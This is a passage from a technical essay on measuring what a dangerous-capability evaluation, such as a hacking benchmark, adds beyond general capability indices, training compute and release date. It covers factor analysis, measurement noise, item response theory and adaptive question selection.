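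A general index that separates small models from large ones very well may therefore be of little use for telling which of two frontier models is better at hacking. GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example, since they score almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index but differ considerably on other tests. An evaluator should measure what an evaluation adds to general capability among the models that the developer is unsure about, because general capability separates those models less well.

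### A deep or a contingent factor

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component, and benchmark scores look much the same under both. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that improves this ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that developers have to train separately, and the scores rise together only because customers want all of them.

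Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is further evidence for the contingent world, although such training could still generalise widely. A better test would be whether scores on a benchmark of something unusual, with no leaked answers, also follow the general component. Outsiders cannot easily run this test because they haven't seen the model's training data and so don't know what is unusual for it.

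If a developer's hacking evaluation has added nothing to the general index so far, this will probably continue in a deep world. In a contingent world, it will continue only as long as developers keep improving hacking and everything else at similar rates. A company that trained one model heavily on security work could produce a case with an ordinary general score, and only the specialised evaluation would catch it. An evaluation with no measured added value on past models may therefore still be worth running, preferably in a cheap version, when missing a case would be very harmful.

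### Whether the factor is only model size

Kearns (2025) takes a more sceptical view in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, arguing that the general factor is mostly a proxy for the scale of the models rather than an ability. The data are the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles.

Kearns starts from the *latent factor model* that psychologists use for intelligence and personality tests. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden capabilities plus an error that belongs to that task alone:

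$$x=Lf+e$$

Here $x$ is the list of a model's scores, $f$ its hidden capabilities, $L$ the weights and $e$ the errors. PCA does not model the errors separately, so a quirk in one benchmark's format can affect the components. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* adds the assumptions that hidden capabilities depend partly on the logarithm of an AI model's parameter count, and that scores follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing and flattens near 100%.

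In the ordinary latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that leaving out size created the illusion of a single dominant factor.

The thesis's other results weaken that conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but without parameter count split the factor almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change in the curve probably explains the split. Removing the effect of size from every task lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a general factor across 591 models from the same leaderboard, and that parameter count explained only 25% of it.

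The clearest evidence that the general factor is more than a proxy for model size comes from a prediction experiment. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and predicted the highest fifth of scores on the omitted task. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for PCA and 3.56 for size alone. The first two do not differ significantly (*p* = 0.64), but size alone predicted worst on all 19 tasks.

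Parameter count is also a crude measure of scale, because it leaves out the amount and quality of training data. Ren and colleagues calculated capabilities scores of 1.10 for Llama-3 8B Instruct and 0.54 for Falcon 40B Instruct, although Falcon has five times as many parameters. The 4,395 models are also far from independent observations. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* that most models on that leaderboard are adaptations of a small set of base models.

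The dispute matters less than it seems for someone building a baseline. If scale explained everything, a developer could use training compute instead of the general index and skip the testing. Scale evidently doesn't explain everything, so the baseline should include both training compute and the general index.

### Building the baseline battery

The baseline starts with a general capability index, which must leave out the evaluation under study because a new test cannot add to an index that already includes it. Existing tests in the same domain are added next, since a developer that already runs two hacking benchmarks wants to know what a third would add. The evaluator should also run the baseline tests with tools and effort comparable to those used for the new test. If only the new test gets careful prompting, some of the apparent gain comes from the prompting.

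Training compute is a surprisingly good predictor, and using it doesn't require running any benchmarks. When a developer doesn't publish the figure, an evaluator can estimate the number of operations as six times the parameter count times the number of training tokens (the words and pieces of words the model learned from). For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 7 × 10²³ operations. Outsiders may not know the parameter or token counts of closed models, however. Ren and colleagues had compute figures for 21 of their 26 chat models, and compute had a rank correlation of 0.80 with MT-Bench, about as high as the correlation for the capabilities score, which took 12 benchmarks to calculate.

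Release date also requires no testing, and it can reflect improvements in data and training methods that compute does not capture. If every case is newer than every control, the sample is unsuitable, because the date alone separates them perfectly and no evaluation can improve on that. The evaluator then needs cases and controls from the same period to measure what the evaluation adds.

A full battery can easily have more benchmarks than there are labelled models. With 39 benchmarks and 20 labelled models, a logistic regression has enough coefficients to fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so the evaluator must first reduce the battery to a few numbers. PCA and factor analysis don't use the labels, so the evaluator can run them on every model with published scores, keep one to three components, and then use the labels to estimate only a few coefficients.

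Parallel analysis is the usual guide to how many components to keep, but it is based on how much variance a component explains, which may have little to do with case status. Epoch AI's second component is only borderline as a summary of all benchmarks, but it separates models that are good at long tasks with software from models that are good at mathematics and video. That difference could matter a great deal for hacking or for automating research. If the evaluator dropped the second component, a new hacking evaluation would be credited with information already in the benchmark scores. Keeping it adds only one coefficient and makes the comparison fairer.

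Reporting only the correlation between a new test and the general index does not show how much the test adds to the index. Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of safety benchmarks publish this correlation, and treat values below 0.4 as low. The correlation is useful as a warning, but Ren and colleagues grant that a low value doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark of pure noise would have a correlation near zero and add nothing. A test that correlates highly with the index across all models can also still usefully improve classification of the few that are hard to classify.

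### When the baseline is noisy

Even a well-chosen baseline measures general capability with some error, so a new test can seem to add something when it only measures the same ability again. Westfall and Yarkoni show this with simulated data on 120 summer days, in which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removes the link between ice cream and deaths, but adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt leaves a partial correlation of 0.33. These ratings had a *reliability* of 0.4, meaning that only 40% of their variance reflected the real temperature. In 10,000 repetitions, ice cream appeared to predict deaths "over and above" heat 92% of the time.

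A short general benchmark is like the heat ratings. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 1 among cases and among controls, and cases average 2 points higher. The benchmark measures this ability with random error that has a standard deviation of 1. Its scores then have a variance of 2 within each class, so $d^2$, the squared distance between the two means in standard deviations, is 4/2 = 2. By the bell-curve formula, Λ is 1 in natural units, or 1.44 bits.

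If we add a second test of the same ability with the same amount of independent error, the average of the two scores has an error variance of 0.5 and a total variance of 1.5, so $d^2$ rises to 2.67 and Λ to 1.92 bits. (The two-test formula gives the same answer, because the scores correlate at 0.5 within each class.) The second test adds 0.48 bits without measuring any new ability. Doubling the length of the first test would add the same 0.48 bits, because it would also halve the error variance.

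The table shows how the gain changes as the baseline gets longer. Its last column is for a different new test, which measures general ability plus a separate skill. Cases average 1 point higher on this skill, which has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and is unrelated to general ability there. The new tests always have their original length, and all amounts are in bits:

| Length of the baseline | Baseline alone | Added by another test of general ability | Added by a test that also measures a separate skill |
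|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 2.56 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| No error | 2.89 | 0 | 0.36 |

With the shortest baseline, the test of the separate skill adds 1.15 bits, but it would add only 0.36 bits if the baseline measured general ability perfectly. Before claiming that a test detects something new, an evaluator should therefore check whether the gain levels off above zero as the baseline gets longer.

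A fair test of added value compares the new evaluation with a longer baseline at equal cost, because a developer deciding what to run next could spend the same money on either. If the new test costs as much as the baseline did, the developer could instead double the baseline's length. That would add only 0.48 bits, so the new test is clearly better value. If the new test costs ten times as much, the same money would make the baseline eleven times as long and add 1.20 bits. The new test is then slightly worse value, although it measures a real skill that the baseline lacks.

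More data do not remove the problem, because a larger sample makes the leftover effect of the noise easier to detect without reducing it. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a useless predictor would appear significant in a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate. The rate was 12% with 30 observations, correlations of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.4, and rose to 76% with 30,000 observations, even with correlations of only 0.2. Raising reliability to 0.8 lowered the two rates to 7% and 25%.

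This inflation may be modest in studies of whole AI models, because their samples are small, but studies of single questions or conversations often have thousands of observations. An evaluator can estimate a benchmark's reliability by splitting its questions into two halves and correlating the scores. If the halves correlate at $r$, the full test has a reliability of $2r/(1+r)$. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the true scores behind noisy measurements and keep the error rate near 5% if their assumptions hold.

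Noise also makes the correlations in *Safetywashing* harder to interpret. Two tests with a reliability of 0.8 each would correlate at only 0.8 even if they measured the same thing. MT-Bench correlates at 0.79 with the capabilities score, so it may measure less that is distinct from general capability than that figure suggests.

### What another question is worth

The halving of error in that example assumed that the extra questions were as informative as the old ones and made independent errors. *Item response theory*, the standard theory of exam questions, shows when this fails. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly is

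$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\delta)}}$$

where $\delta$ is the question's difficulty and $\alpha$ measures how sharply the question distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. The question's *Fisher information* about ability is $\alpha^2p(1-p)$. This is a different quantity from information in bits. It adds up over independent questions, and the variance of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the total.

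A question's Fisher information is highest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. For equal $\alpha$, a question that the model solves half the time provides about as much information as five that it solves 95% of the time, or 25 that it solves 99% of the time. A long benchmark of easy questions can therefore be a noisy baseline for strong models.

Questions also overlap in what they measure. If one of two models with equal general ability knows more about birds, all the questions about birds favour it. If the leftover errors on any two questions are correlated, the earlier formula for model families applies, with the whole benchmark as one family. Even with a correlation of only 0.01, 100 questions are worth about 50 independent ones, 1,000 are worth 91, and no number of questions is worth more than 100. To lengthen a baseline usefully, an evaluator has to add new kinds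 of question.

Correlations this small are hard to measure. Across 65 models, the correlation for a single pair of questions has a standard error of about 0.12, so the evaluator has to average over many pairs. That requires each model's answer to each question, but developers often publish only total scores. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that total scores cannot show whether a benchmark's questions separate models or whether the benchmark duplicates earlier ones. With the individual answers, an evaluator can also spot suspicious questions, such as those that models with high scores on the rest of the benchmark tend to get wrong.

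### How far a small baseline goes

Krumdick and colleagues collected the WILD dataset to find out how few questions they needed to predict a model's performance elsewhere. It contains 65 models' responses to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks. One component explains almost 70% of the variance in the responses, and at most three components are larger than expected from random data.

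The researchers fitted an item response model, with one general ability that affects every question and a few further dimensions, to all the answers from 55 AI models. They then treated each of the other ten AI models as new. The procedure chose a question, recorded whether the AI model got it right, updated the estimate of its abilities, and chose the next question to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the AI models.

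After 16 questions, the procedure predicted a new model's accuracy on 112 tasks it had not yet attempted with an average error below 7 percentage points. Increasing the number of questions to 128 only reduced the error to below 6 points. When the procedure predicted accuracy on the same task that the questions came from, the average error was 8.5 points after two questions, 5.5 after 16 and 3.4 after 128. Each eightfold increase cut the error by a little more than a third, whereas purely random error would have fallen by about two-thirds. The estimates improve slowly partly because they start from the other 55 models' scores, which already give a good guess. The accuracy being predicted is also measured on only 128 questions, so some of the error cannot be removed.

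Counting questions understates the differences in cost. For GPT-4o, a question about a faulty table cost 60 times as much as one about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore had the procedure choose questions by their information per token. This reduced the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection took almost 400,000. Choosing the questions that used the fewest tokens worked much worse than choosing by information per token, because many of those questions provide little information.

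These figures set a demanding standard for new evaluations. With 22,000 tokens, a developer can learn most of what general ability predicts about a model's performance on a wide range of ordinary tasks. An expensive evaluation adds very little to that if anyone could have predicted its score to within its margin of error.

The standard applies less clearly to dangerous capabilities. WILD consists mostly of short tasks with definite answers, and Krumdick and colleagues warn that long tasks, such as planning over many steps or using tools, may draw on abilities that it hardly covers. Their main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, although accuracy did not clearly fall in a small check with one such model, Sonnet 4.6. ADeLe's predictions, based on ratings of each question's demands, likewise covered single questions rather than weeks of work on a hardened network. The method also needs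 many models' answers to the target tasks before it can predict a new model's, so a developer with a new hacking evaluation would first have to run it in full on dozens of models.

An average error of 7 points can also be too large for a decision that depends on a cut-off. The CVE-Bench scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor were 3 points apart, so predictions from general ability could easily have put the two models in the wrong order.
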